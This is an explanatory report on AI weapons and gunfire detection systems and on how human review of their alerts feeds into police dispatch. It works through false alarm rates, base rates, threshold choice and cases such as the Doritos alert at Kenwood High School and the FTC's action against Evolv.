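# Human Review of Automated Alarms and the Decision to Send an Emergency Response

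## How an automated alarm reaches the police

Automated threat detection software searches camera images, sound or text for signs of violence and notifies people who can act on them. Schools, hospitals, transit agencies and police departments buy these systems hoping to learn of an attack sooner than they would from a phone call. The best-known products in the United States search video for guns or use microphones to detect gunfire. Companies that run chatbots also scan users' conversations for threats.

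All of these systems send a message, called an alert, when their score for an object, sound or conversation passes a set level. People then decide on a response, which may be a second look at the picture or several cars of armed officers. In most systems, at least one reviewer looks at the alert and confirms or cancels it before others act.

Such a chain can bring police with drawn guns to someone who has done nothing wrong, as happened at Kenwood High School in Maryland in October 2025. It can also fail to bring police to a real attacker, because the software sent no alert or because a person dismissed it.

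### Cameras, microphones and conversations

Omnilert, a Virginia company, and its competitor ZeroEyes sell software that looks for guns in video from a building's existing security cameras. More than 600 schools in 50 districts use Omnilert's software, according to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*. Omnilert's *AI Gun Detection Technology* describes how the software finds a human body in the picture, looks for a firearm close to it, and then follows both through successive frames to judge whether the person is brandishing the gun. The gun has to be in view, and ZeroEyes tells customers that its own software does not detect concealed or holstered weapons. ZeroEyes also says that, as a rule of thumb, the object must fill at least 0.1% of the pixels in the frame, which in a 1920 by 1080 picture is about 2,070 pixels, or a patch about 45 pixels square.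 A pistol at the far end of a car park may therefore be too small to detect.

ShotSpotter locates gunfire by sound, using microphones that its maker, SoundThinking (called ShotSpotter until 2023), installs on utility poles and light posts across a neighbourhood. The City of San Francisco (2021) reported 20 to 25 sensors per square mile; the Illinois Criminal Justice Information Authority's *Police Technology* gives 15 to 20. The sensors react to short, loud bangs. Sound travels about 340 metres per second, so sensors at different distances record the same bang at slightly different times, and the system uses those differences to calculate where it came from. SoundThinking's *From Detection to Conviction* compares this to how seismologists locate an earthquake's centre. Software then sorts gunfire from other noise. SoundThinking says more than 180 cities use the system and reported 200,876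 published alerts for 2025.

Chatbot companies have only what people type to work with, not camera images or the sound of gunshots. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists the tools that scan ChatGPT conversations: classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), reasoning models, blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known material. Detection is difficult largely because a single message may look harmless when a series of conversations does not. No school security office or police control room has a contract for these alerts, so the company's own staff make every decision up to the call to the police.

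### One alert, link by link

Baltimore County, Maryland, uses nearly all the steps that can come between an automated alarm and the police. The county's public schools adopted Omnilert in 2023 and had it in all 165 schools by the following spring, on more than 7,000 cameras by the district's count. The Baltimore Banner, citing the state inspector general for education, puts the number at 9,500.

The cameras record all day, but nobody at the company watches the feeds. ZeroEyes told Undark that its monitoring screens stay blank until the software identifies a gun. Someone made the important decisions at this stage months earlier, by choosing where the cameras point and which of them run gun detection. Omnilert recommends turning on detection for every eligible camera, which implies that some customers have not done so.

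When an object near a person looks like a firearm, the classifier scores it in a fraction of a second, and the system sends an alert if the score is above a threshold. No human makes a decision at this point, but people set the threshold beforehand, and they may have set it low on purpose because they expect a reviewer to catch the mistakes. ZeroEyes says it prioritizes finding guns over limiting false positives and relies on its analysts to filter those out. Officials at Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida, which uses ZeroEyes, describe a system that sends an alert for anything even remotely resembling a gun.

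A reviewer at the company checks the alert next. In Baltimore County, alerts that meet the threshold go first to Omnilert's monitoring staff, according to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026). The reviewer gets a full still image, a close-up of the suspected gun, a short video clip and a map, according to Omnilert's *Real-Time Human Verification*. ZeroEyes analysts, most of them presumably unfamiliar with the building, get an image with a box drawn around the object. They check whether it is a real firearm, how the person is behaving and who is nearby, and they look at any other available camera angles. ZeroEyes (2026) says that this takes "as fast as 3-5 seconds", which is a best case, not an average.

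The people who monitor alerts make most of the human decisions in the chain. Maryland's inspector general found that the monitoring stage in Baltimore County filtered out 96% of the objects the software had flagged. But this stage is optional, because Omnilert offers to deliver alerts "verified or unverified". Customers who want alerts reviewed can use Omnilert, their own security centre, a group of staff with the app on their phones or a third firm. Buyers who are told that a human checks every alert should therefore ask who does the checking.

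An alert that passes the company's review goes to the local reviewer. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) assigns this job to the district's Department of School Safety, whose staff validate or cancel the alert. The department notifies the county police only if its staff validate it. Principals and other staff receive the same alerts and the cancellations "for awareness purposes". The update sets no time limit for the review, which took at most two minutes in the Kenwood case. Local reviewers work from much the same images as the company's reviewers, but they can call someone in the building and can know things the company cannot, such as that the drama club is rehearsing with a prop rifle.

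Some alarms reach the police without going through the school first. ZeroEyes says its analysts call 911 directly and notify on-site security at the same time, so a school may learn of the alert only when the police do.

A dispatcher then decides which police or other emergency services to send and how urgently. ZeroEyes offers dispatchers the exact location and camera view, a description of the person and the gun, and updates as things change. If the call comes by ordinary telephone, the dispatcher has only the caller's words. The responding officer gets an even shorter account by radio or phone, and is the first person involved who can look at the scene directly.

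The best measurements of how long this process takes come from ShotSpotter in New York. For the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*, auditors timed 943 alerts from June 2023. On average, the police received an alert 43 seconds after the sound, officers were on their way 50 seconds later, and the first unit arrived 3 minutes after that. The software and the company reviewer together accounted for less than a sixth of the total of 4 minutes 33 seconds. Thirty more seconds of review would have lengthened the total by about 11%.

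ShotSpotter's software first screens out sounds that are probably fireworks or helicopters. For each remaining sound, a reviewer gets a clip that begins two seconds before the bang and ends four seconds after it, with a picture of the sound wave and the number of sensors that picked it up. The Associated Press' *Confidential document reveals key human role in gunshot tech* (2023) describes the company's manual, under which reviewers consider whether the sound has the cadence of gunfire and whether the wave looks like "a sideways Christmas tree". They have less than a minute to decide and may overrule the software. The company said in 2021 that they did so about 10% of the time. Since June 2022, reviewers no longer see the software's confidence level.

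If the reviewer decides the sound was gunfire, the alert goes to the police department's operations division, then to the precinct and to officers' phones. It gives the number of shots and notes if there seem to be several shooters or an automatic weapon. Buyers can also choose a system without human review. The City of Sacramento (2025), comparing vendors, described a competing vendor whose software would send its detections straight to the police.

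OpenAI's reviewers see the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, escalate it or ban the account. A small number of cases get a deeper investigation with structured criteria, and the company notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. OpenAI's description of the process includes no time limit for any step.

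### What a reviewer can check, and how fast harm may follow

Reviewers of camera alarms have more evidence to check than reviewers of other alarms. They can see the object, another camera may show it from the side, and ten more seconds of video may show that the supposed pistol is something harmless, such as food. The person is usually still there. But someone holding a real gun can start firing while the reviewer waits for a better frame.

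Gunfire is over before anyone reviews the recording. The reviewer can replay the clip and compare sensors but will get no further evidence from the sound, and a ShotSpotter alert doesn't show a shooter or a victim. New York police sometimes check street cameras for them. If the alert is right, someone may already be bleeding, so a fast response matters as much for reaching the wounded and recovering shell casings as for stopping an attack.

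When the alarm comes from a conversation, an attack may be days or months away, or may never happen. The reviewer can read everything the user has written, but can't tell from the text whether the user means it, owns a weapon or is writing a novel. A company employee has few ways to find out, which limits how much the extra time helps.

The systems also differ in whom a false alarm affects. A false camera alert comes with a picture of a particular person, and officers arrive looking for that person. A false ShotSpotter alert sends them to a spot on the map, where they may meet whoever is there. A mistaken report about a conversation points to the account holder.

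### Counting the errors

A false alarm, or false positive, is an alert when there is no danger. A miss, or false negative, is a real danger that produces no alert, or whose alert someone wrongly dismisses. Three rates follow from these, and they are easiest to see in an example with made-up figures. Suppose a camera system examines 10,000 objects in people's hands, of which 10 are guns.

| | Gun | No gun | Total |
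|---|---|---|---|
| Objects examined | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |
| Software sends an alert | 9 | 90 | 99 |
| Reviewer passes the alert on | 8 | 5 | 13 |

The base rate is the share of examined objects that are real dangers, here 10 in 10,000, or 0.1%. Sensitivity is the share of real dangers that the system flags, which is 9 in 10, or 90%, for the software alone. Precision is the share of alerts that are real. Here it is 9 in 99, or about 9%, even though the software wrongly flagged fewer than one in a hundred harmless objects.

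The last row shows why it matters which stage of the chain a figure comes from. After review, precision is 8 in 13, about 62%, but sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 80% because the reviewer dismissed one real gun along with 85 harmless objects. A vendor could truthfully advertise 90% sensitivity and 62% precision together, though no single stage achieves both.

New York's contract with ShotSpotter divides misses into "missed incidents", which the system never detected, and "false negatives", which the software or a reviewer mistook for something else. Both are misses in the sense used here. Officers sent to a reported gunshot often find nothing, but that does not prove that nobody fired. The police department labels such alerts "unconfirmed" and uses "unfounded" for cases like firecrackers. ShotSpotter's precision therefore depends on how the unconfirmed alerts are counted.

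### Whether the alert is right, and whether the response fits

An alert is right if there was a gun, but whether the response fits depends on what people knew when they acted and what they would have had to give up to find out more. Public argument about these systems tends to confuse the two questions. Software may correctly detect a rifle held by a police officer at a training drill, and sending a tactical team would still make no sense. It may also be wrong about an object in a corridor full of children that any careful reviewer would have taken for a rifle, and a fast armed response would then be reasonable on the evidence. Replicas make it harder to say whether an alert was right. Matthews notes that some of Baltimore County's alerts involved replica weapons, so the software had detected the shape it was designed to find even though there was no gun.

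Several products let one reviewer decide at once whether a threat is real and whether to call the police. In Omnilert's interface, a reviewer can confirm a threat and, with a tap or click, call the police, lock the doors and sound the alarms. ZeroEyes promises customers that an alert from its analysts is a real threat that requires a response. The Associated Press found that New York police asked ShotSpotter not to send alerts marked "probable gunfire" and to classify each sound firmly as gunfire or not. In June 2023, the department sent officers to every alert it received. A reviewer who was 70% sure a sound was gunfire would have had to either dismiss it or send an alert that showed no doubt.

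Under Baltimore County's written procedure, the company's reviewer judges the image, and a separate office responsible for the schools decides whether to call the police. This second step adds a minute or two, and everyone involved in it must know what the reviewer decided.

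## Estimating how many alarms will be false

Anyone who knows the base rate, the sensitivity and the false alarm rate can forecast what share of a system's alerts will be false. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless things that the system flags by mistake.

In the made-up example above, software examined 10,000 objects, 10 of them guns, and sent 9 correct alerts and 90 false ones. In most schools guns are surely much rarer than that. If the same software examined a million objects, 10 of them guns, it would still find 9. But it would also flag about 0.9% of the 999,990 harmless objects, the same rate as before, which is roughly 9,000 false alerts. Precision would drop from 9% to 0.1% because guns were rarer, even though the software was the same.

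The general formula is Bayes' rule, a theorem that gives the probability of something once evidence for it has come in:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

The formula divides the real alerts by all alerts, real and false. When the danger is rare, false alerts far outnumber real ones, and precision is close to sensitivity × base rate ÷ false alarm rate. In the million-object example, raising sensitivity from 90% to 100% would catch one more gun but barely change precision, while halving the false alarm rate would nearly double precision. For half the alerts to be real, the software could raise only 9 false alarms per million harmless objects, instead of 9,000.

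### Twelve a day in Baltimore County

The state inspector general for education reported that Baltimore County's camera system had produced thousands of alerts since 2023, of which fewer than 1% required staff to notify police, according to The Baltimore Banner. Lon Engel, a lawyer for the students whom police stopped at Kenwood, told WMAR-2 News that the county has 12 false positives a day. That comes to about 4,400 a year, which is consistent with the inspector general's figure.

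Turning 12 a day into an error rate requires an assumption about how much video the software examines. Suppose that all 9,500 cameras in the inspector general's count run day and night at 15 frames a second, a speed that Omnilert quotes when it describes how many cameras one graphics card can handle. Each camera then produces 1,296,000 frames a day, and the district produces about 12.3 billion. Twelve false alarms a day is about one per billion frames. The same 12 look quite different in other units:

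| Unit | False alarms, at 12 a day across the district |
|---|---|
| Per frame | about one in a billion |
| Per camera | one every 2 years and 2 months |
| Per school (165 schools) | one every two weeks |

The assumption could be quite wrong. With the district's lower camera count, the rate would be 1.3 per billion frames. If the software analyzed only one frame a second, the rate would be about 15 per billion. Successive frames are also nearly identical, so a billion frames are not a billion independent tests, and a per-frame rate makes the software look more accurate than it is. These uncertainties do not change the conclusion much.

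It also matters whether Engel's figure counts alerts before or after human review. If the 12 are alerts that Omnilert's monitoring staff passed on, and those staff filter out 96% of what the software flags, then the software flags around 300 objects a day, or one per 41 million frames.

Either way, a vendor could truthfully advertise that such software classifies more than 99.99999% of frames correctly. If one person a year showed a real gun to a camera and the software always detected it, the county would get one true alert and about 4,400 false ones each year, a precision of 0.02%. For half the alerts to be real, the software could raise only one false alert a year, or one in 4.5 trillion frames.

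The inspector general's "fewer than 1%" is only a rough measure of precision. The students' lawyers cite it in the lawsuit as a finding that more than 99% of alerts were false positives, according to WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response*. But some of those alerts may have been for replicas or police officers' own guns. A police response also does not prove that an alert was real. Officers searched Parkville High School after an Omnilert warning and found no threat, according to CBS News' *AI gun detection system triggers false alarm at Baltimore County high school*. The safest reading is that well under 1% of the county's alerts involved a real danger.

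### What the advertised figures leave out

Vendors rarely publish the numbers that Bayes' rule requires. ZeroEyes (2026) claims thousands of accurate firearm detections, and it told Undark that it had identified more than 1,000 "fake and real guns". These counts of successes can't be used to calculate precision without the number of false alerts, or sensitivity without the number of missed guns. Omnilert calls its accuracy "unmatched in the industry" but gives no error rate.

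International Business Times UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* reported that the students' lawyers allege the Kenwood alert carried a 90% confidence rating. That rating would mean a nine in ten chance of a gun only if the score were calibrated to the place where the software runs. Suppose a developer calibrated the score on images, half of which contained guns. A score of 90% would then mean that guns get that score nine times as often as harmless objects do. In a school where one object in 100,000 is a gun, an object with that score would have only about a 9 in 100,000 chance of being a gun. One wrong alert at 90% doesn't show that the score is badly calibrated, since a well-calibrated score of 90% is wrong one time in ten. A district could check the calibration by tallying how many of its 90% alerts were guns.

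Overall accuracy, the share of all judgements that are correct, is the least useful of these figures. If one student in a thousand carries a weapon, a detector that never sends an alert is 99.9% accurate. Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania tested a detector from CurvePoint, a Carnegie Mellon University spinout, that uses disturbances in Wi-Fi signals to find concealed weapons. The school hoped for 95% accuracy, according to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026). Even at that accuracy, a detector that wrongly flagged 5% of 2,000 arriving students would have stopped 100 of them every morning. The school switched the system off after it kept mistaking binders, metal water bottles and battery packs for weapons, and the superintendent said it was "not near 95%". CurvePoint's co-founder replied that Hempfield was a test site, not an operational deployment.

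Developers usually measure sensitivity on pictures in which a gun is visible, so their figures leave out attacks in which the gun is never visible to a camera. In January 2025, a student at Antioch High School in Nashville killed one schoolmate and wounded another before killing himself. Omnilert's software was running, but the company told Undark that the gun never appeared in view of a camera with gun detection switched on. As a hypothetical example, if software detects 95% of visible guns, but only half of attackers show a gun to a covered camera before they fire, it will warn of fewer than half of attacks. Real percentages are hard to find. Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University, told Undark that the algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint but that nobody yet knows how well they work in the real world.

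### Walk-through scanners

Scanners at school doors screen every student who enters, including those with hidden weapons, so the base rate is easier to estimate than for cameras. The Massachusetts company Evolv sells the best-known one, Express, which uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to assess the size, shape and composition of objects as people walk through. Baltimore City's school district, which is separate from the county's, has 53 Express scanners in 27 high schools.

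The scanners process about 14,000 entries each morning, and about 30% of these trigger an alert, according to WCBM's *Baltimore City Schools says AI weapons detection technology only used at school*. That is about 4,200 alerts a morning, or 156 per school. At that rate, a 180-day school year would bring about 756,000 alerts. Most are for things like laptops, glasses cases and water bottles. The district told a City Council committee that the scanners had found no guns in the previous school year and one BB gun so far in the current one.

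For an earlier pilot in six schools, the district reported the number of weapons found as well as the number of alerts. In Baltimore Fishbowl's *Baltimore City considers new weapons detection system for all public high schools*, a district spokesperson said the scanners found 10 weapons from about 17,500 alerts and 73,000 scans, and described this as 1% of alerts. The correct figure is 0.06%, since 1% would have been 175 weapons. The scanners flagged nearly a quarter of all entries, so even if they missed nothing, a flagged student was only about four times as likely to have a weapon as a student picked at random.

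New York City's trial of Evolv scanners in the subway sounds better, mostly because the police divided false alarms by all scans instead of by alerts. ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* reported 118 false positives in 2,749 scans, a rate the police gave as 4.29%. The scanners also found 12 knives, so 118 of the 130 alerts were false, or 91%. Both percentages are correct, but the first measures how likely a passenger is to be searched needlessly, while an officer deciding whether to believe an alert needs the second.

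A false alarm rate that would be intolerable if each alert brought police may be acceptable if an alert leads only to a bag search, which mainly takes staff time. If each search took 30 seconds, Baltimore City's schools would spend 35 hours of staff time on searches every morning. The Maryland Center for School Safety's *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025) puts the minimum at two staff per lane, and one Maryland district reported an average cost of $82,000 a year for a full-time employee. Districts in the state paid about $100,000 for each scanner with AI, against $17,500 for a simpler walk-through detector. The AI scanners are supposed to produce fewer false alarms, so a buyer has good reason to ask how large the reduction is.

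### Utica and the case against Evolv

In October 2022 a student carried a hunting knife with a seven-inch blade through the Evolv scanners at Proctor High School in Utica, New York, and later stabbed a classmate. The victim's lawyers blame the scanner for missing the knife, Louisville Public Media (2023) reported. KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools* reports that school officials then raised the scanners' sensitivity, which doubled the false alarm rate to 50%. The rate had therefore been about 25% when the scanner missed the knife, close to the rate in Baltimore City's pilot, so frequent alarms do not show that a scanner detects weapons reliably. The district later went back to ordinary metal detectors.

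Two years after the stabbing, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive advertising, sued Evolv. It alleged that the company had falsely claimed that Express would detect all weapons, ignore harmless personal items, raise fewer false alarms than metal detectors and cut labour costs by 70%. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) summarises the technical charge that the scanners did not reliably detect guns and knives at average settings, and that at settings that detected them better, false alarms rose as high as 50% and most of the advantage over metal detectors disappeared. Gizmodo's *Feds Say Evolv Is Over Hyping AI Tech in Gun Detectors* describes a scanner that missed an off-duty police officer's gun but raised an alarm over a student's lunchbox.

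The FTC also objected to how Evolv used a 2021 test of its scanners, which a sports security centre at the University of Southern Mississippi ran at a stadium in Columbus, Ohio. Evolv advertised the resulting report as the work of a fully independent third party, but the FTC alleged that Evolv had helped design the experiment and had worked with the centre to remove unfavourable findings. NBC 5 Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv 'made false claims,' 'misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities* compared the 25-page public report with a 52-page version that Evolv had withheld. In the longer version, the scanners detected only 58% of knives and missed two micro-compact handguns.

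Evolv settled without admitting the allegations. The court order, which accompanies the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), took effect on 5 December 2024. It allows Evolv to make claims about weapons detection, false alarm rates, speed, labour costs or test results only if they are not misleading and the company has competent and reliable evidence for them when it makes them. Evolv also had to let some schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. Schools could not cancel if they had bought 15 or more scanners, had run a pilot of at least 30 days before buying, or had added scanners more than 45 days after first using them.

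The remedy was therefore small. By its own count, Evolv (2024) had to offer cancellation on about 237 of its 5,323 scanners. It paid no penalty, and under the order it can still sell the same scanner. The company said the inquiry concerned past marketing language and did not challenge the product's effectiveness, but the FTC's complaint did include missed weapons. Evolv later agreed to pay $15 million to investors who had accused it of overstating the scanner's effectiveness, among other things, according to Law360's *In re Evolv Technologies Holdings Inc. Securities Litigation*.

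The order does not oblige Evolv to publish its error rates, so buyers still have to ask for them.

### Figures to demand before buying

No vendor can state the precision a buyer will get, because it depends on the buyer's own base rate. A vendor can supply what goes into the calculation:

- The number of alerts per camera per day, or per 1,000 people scanned, at a customer of a similar kind, using the settings the buyer intends to use. Multiplying this by the buyer's own cameras or entries gives the daily workload. For cameras, the vendor should give the figure both before and after its staff have reviewed the alerts.
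- How many of those alerts were real weapons, with replicas and police officers' guns counted separately.
- The detection rate for each type of weapon, including small handguns and knives, at those same settings, with the number of attempts. Twenty detections out of twenty sounds perfect, but a system that misses one weapon in eight would manage it about 7% of the time.
- The weapons and places that the system does not cover, such as concealed guns or cameras without detection switched on.
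- The complete test reports, and who designed and paid for the tests.

A buyer can measure false alarms without the vendor's help. At 12 alerts a day, a month's pilot yields about 360, enough to estimate the daily number to within roughly 10%. The month will probably pass without a real gun, so the buyer will learn almost nothing about how often the system misses one. Measuring misses requires a staged test, in which people carry weapons past the buyer's own cameras or through its doors while no students are there.

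## Choosing the alert threshold

A school district can reduce false alarms by raising the alert threshold, but some real guns will then score too low to trigger an alert. Someone makes this tradeoff for every system, even if only by keeping the vendor's default setting. Swets (1992), in *The Science of Choosing the Right Decision Threshold in High-Stakes Diagnostics*, described the same problem in many fields where evidence comes in degrees but the decision has to be yes or no.

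### How moving the threshold trades one error for another

The usual way to analyse the choice is signal detection theory. Engineers developed it in the 1950s for electronic signals, and psychologists adopted it to study perception. The standard text is a 1966 book by David Green and John Swets. Lynn and Barrett (2014) explain the theory in a tutorial as a model of optimal decisions. Scurich (2022) proposed it for security work, where people must judge from limited information whether others are dangerous and will inevitably make some mistakes.

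Choosing a threshold involves a tradeoff because normal and abnormal cases can have the same score. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates this with glaucoma, an eye disease that usually raises the pressure in the eye. In this simplified example, normal eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50. A reading of 45 must come from a diseased eye, but a reading of 25 could come from either. A doctor who diagnoses glaucoma at 30 or above will miss some patients and misdiagnose some healthy people. Lowering the threshold to 20 means fewer missed patients but more healthy people misdiagnosed.

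Gun detection works the same way. Most harmless objects get low scores and most guns get high ones, but a phone held like a pistol may outscore a real pistol half hidden by a sleeve.

Lowering the threshold can add many false alarms for each extra case found. In an example about breast cancer, Swets and colleagues compare following up every woman whose chance of cancer is above 5% with following up every woman above 2%. The stricter rule finds 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly alarms 20 of every 100 healthy women. The looser rule finds 95 and wrongly alarms 50. In a group of 10,000 women, 100 of whom had cancer, the looser rule would find 15 more cancers and wrongly alarm 2,970 more women, or 198 for each extra cancer found.

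Plotting sensitivity against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Changing the threshold moves the system along its curve. Only better software or clearer pictures can raise the curve so that the system catches more guns for the same number of false alarms.

Buyers who compare vendors on detection rate alone can mistake a low threshold for good software. Swets and colleagues describe two HIV blood tests that were equally accurate overall but whose manufacturers had set different thresholds. One caught 95% of infected samples and wrongly flagged 17% of clean ones, while the other caught 92% and wrongly flagged 5%. Neither manufacturer appears to have published a reason for its choice. A gun detection vendor could likewise raise its advertised detection rate by lowering the threshold, so buyers should ask for detection and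 false alarm rates at several thresholds.

### When a response is worth sending

Suppose there is a probability *p* that the danger behind an alert is real. Let H be the harm of an unwarranted response, such as fear, injury or the chance that police shoot someone. Let B be the harm that a warranted response averts, after subtracting any harm the response does itself. Sending police gains *p* × B on average and costs (1 − *p*) × H. Sending nobody gains and costs nothing. So police should go when *p* × B is greater than (1 − *p*) × H, which rearranges to:

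*p* > H ÷ (H + B)

If B equals H, police should go when danger is more likely than not. If B is 10 times H, they should go when the probability of danger is above about 9%, and if B is 100 times H, when it is above about 1%. B divided by H is also the number of unwarranted responses worth accepting for one warranted response.

Swets and colleagues give an older version of this rule, from 1954, which shows how the base rate comes in. In the notation used here, a person should act only if the evidence is at least this many times as likely to come from a real danger as from something harmless:

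((1 − base rate) ÷ base rate) × (H ÷ B)

With 10 guns among a million objects, the first part is about 100,000. If B equals H, the evidence must be 100,000 times as likely to come from a gun as from a harmless object. If B is 1,000 times H, it only needs to be 100 times as likely.

The right threshold therefore varies from place to place even when the harms are the same. Swets and colleagues estimate that HIV infection rates ranged from 30 per 100,000 among low-risk blood donors to 45,000 per 100,000 among visitors to methadone clinics. With costs and benefits held equal, the strength of evidence needed for a positive result falls from about 3,000 to about 1 between those groups, but the manufacturers did not change their thresholds. Using the same gun detector setting in a primary school and in a shop that has been robbed five times would be the same mistake.

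The rule applies to each alert, and an average over all alerts can mislead. Suppose 5 of 1,000 alerts are for real guns, with 4 among the 100 highest-scoring alerts and 1 among the other 900. If B is 500 times H, police should respond to any alert with more than a 0.2% chance of being real. Counting H as one unit, sending police to all 1,000 alerts does 2,500 units of good and 995 of harm, for a net gain of 1,505. Sending them only to the top 100 does 2,000 units of good and 96 of harm, for a net gain of 1,904. Responding to the other 900 therefore does more harm than good, even though the average alert, at 0.5%, is above the threshold.

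Nobody has agreed figures for H and B, and officials rarely want to supply them. Swets and colleagues note that no court has ever said how many safe people a hospital should detain to avoid discharging one who turns out to be violent. Any threshold nonetheless implies a ratio of B to H. Herzog (2016), in *Misses vs. False Alarms in High-Stakes Decisions*, proposed quantifying the ratio of benefits to harms in medical decisions, since the people who make them are often unable or unwilling to state it. A school district can do the same for police responses by working out what ratio its current practice implies. If it sends police to every alert when one in 200 is real, it is acting as if B were at least 199 times H. Its school board could then debate whether that ratio is right.

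### Whether a missed gun is the worst outcome

After the Kenwood students sued, Omnilert told WMAR-2 News that it designed its system to pass every possible gun on to human reviewers because "missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome." Most people would agree, but a district setting a threshold also needs to know how much worse a missed gun is than a false alarm, and how likely each one is.

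Suppose B is 1,000 times H. Police should then go whenever the chance of real danger is above 0.1%. If one alert in 200 is real, armed officers would go to nearly every alert. For the made-up software that finds 9 guns and raises about 9,000 false alarms, the benefit of the 9 warranted responses would roughly equal the harm of the unwarranted ones. Sending armed police to harmless students about 9,000 times to reach 9 guns would then be no worse than doing nothing. The students' lawyer reports 12 false alarms a day in Baltimore County. If armed police responded to all of them, they would arrive at a school there about every two hours.

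Hardly anyone would accept that, partly because 1,000 is probably too high. B is an average over every real gun the cameras pick up, including those whose owners never meant to fire them that day, so it is lower than the figure one would choose by picturing a massacre. It also counts only the harm that police arrive in time to prevent. At Antioch, the attacker fired 10 shots in 17 seconds, according to Undark. At Kenwood, the first officer arrived about two minutes after police were sent, which is fast but would have been far too slow to prevent the Antioch shots.

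H also includes harm beyond the initial fright. The Kenwood officers had come for Taki Allen, a 16-year-old holding a bag of Doritos. The Baltimore Banner reported that they handcuffed and searched Allen and three friends, and that Allen went into therapy and now avoids the benches where it happened. The students' lawyer says one officer thanked them for not running away, because "that would have been a real problem."

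Suppose, using invented figures, that one in 50 of the guns that cameras detect would otherwise kill somebody, and that a fast response prevents half of those deaths. B is then 0.01 deaths. If police killed someone in one of every 10,000 unwarranted armed responses, H would be at least 0.0001 deaths. B would be at most 100 times H, and the threshold for sending armed police would rise from 0.1% to at least 1%. Other guesses would give a different threshold, but any serious estimate has to count both the deaths a response prevents and the deaths it causes.

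Vendors disagree about how to describe the errors. *Best Practices for Eagle Eye Gun Detection* (2025), from Eagle Eye Networks, a competitor of Omnilert, says that false positives can cause needless panic and strain emergency services, and that false negatives may leave a threat undetected.

Another objection is that the rule is unfair. It adds up harm without regard to who suffers it, so a large enough benefit to everyone could justify stopping the same few students repeatedly. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert*, which sets out the plaintiffs' case, argues that Black and brown children already face wrongful targeting and that technology which triggers police responses can make this worse. It also says officers should have reason to suspect each person they stop, and that an alert alone should not be enough. On this view, an armed stop requires a minimum standard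 of evidence, however large B is.

### The value of looking first

So far the choice has been between sending police and doing nothing, but a person can also check the image first. Although this can prevent most unwarranted responses, it usually delays police by a few seconds to a minute or two, and reviewers occasionally mistake a real gun for something else.

Suppose again that B is 1,000 times H and that 0.5% of alerts are real. Reviewers clear 99% of the false alarms but also wrongly clear 2% of the real ones, and the delay costs 5% of the benefit of a warranted response. All of these numbers are invented. For every 1,000 alerts, the two policies compare as follows, counting H as one unit:

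| | Police at once | Review first |
|---|---|---|
| Real dangers that police respond to | 5 | 4.9 |
| Harm averted | 5,000 | 4,655 |
| Unwarranted armed responses | 995 | about 10 |
| Net gain | 4,005 | 4,645 |
| Net gain per alert | 4.0 | 4.6 |

Reviewing alerts before sending police is the better choice in this example, even though a missed gun is counted as a thousand times worse than a false alarm. Police respond to about 15 alerts instead of 1,000, and a third of the 15 are real.

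The result depends much more on how reviewers treat real guns than on how well they catch false alarms. Reviewers who cleared only half the false alarms would still gain 4.2 units per alert, more than immediate dispatch. But if they wrongly cleared a fifth of the real guns, the gain would drop to 3.8 units, less than immediate dispatch. The two policies break even when reviewers wrongly clear about 15% of real guns. If reviewers wrongly clear only the original 2%, the policies break even when the delay removes about 18% of the benefit, which is possible if somebody is already shooting. Evidence on how often reviewers clear real guns is therefore crucial to the case for human review.

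Omnilert's argument would also count against the company's own reviewers if B were more than about 2,900 times H and the other figures stayed the same. Police should then go before anyone looks at the picture, because the small loss from delay and wrongly cleared guns would outweigh almost a thousand unwarranted armed responses. Omnilert sells a review service and says that human review matters, so it presumably believes either that the ratio is lower or that its reviewers lose much less than the example assumes.

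With three options, there are two thresholds, one for having someone look and a much higher one for sending police without waiting. Using the same invented figures for reviewers and delay, the thresholds are:

| B as a multiple of H | No review available: send police above | Review available: have someone look above | Review available: send police at once above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 0.1% | 59% |
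| 100 | 1% | 0.01% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001% | 1.4% |

The option of human review raises the threshold for immediate dispatch about fourteenfold when B is 1,000 times H. It also makes some alerts worth reviewing that would not justify any response by themselves. The thresholds for review leave out the reviewer's time, which would raise them. Swets and colleagues note that people with several graded actions available can set two or three thresholds at once. A school has more than three options, since it can also call a teacher or send an unarmed guard, and each of those needs its own threshold.

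Omnilert's argument makes more sense when it applies only to review. If the next step after an alert is for a trained person to look at a picture for ten seconds, a false alert does very little harm, and missing a gun to save those ten seconds would be foolish. A low alert threshold is then reasonable.

If a low alert threshold means reviewers see nothing but false alarms, they may stop paying attention. Aviation had this problem with cockpit warnings. According to Swets and colleagues, buyers commonly required the devices to detect nearly every danger but set no limit on false alarms. Officials later wondered whether one true alarm in 20 was enough to keep pilots responding quickly, and the US Federal Aviation Administration ordered a shutdown of collision-warning devices on airliners because they badly distracted pilots and controllers.

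Lowering the threshold can reduce the number of guns reported to police. Suppose that software detects 90% of visible guns and reviewers wrongly dismiss 2% of those, so 88.2% are reported. A lower threshold raises detection to 95% but triples the number of alerts, and the busier reviewers now wrongly dismiss 8% of the detected guns. Only 87.4% would then be reported. A district that adjusts its threshold should measure how many guns are reported to police after review, as well as how many the software detects.

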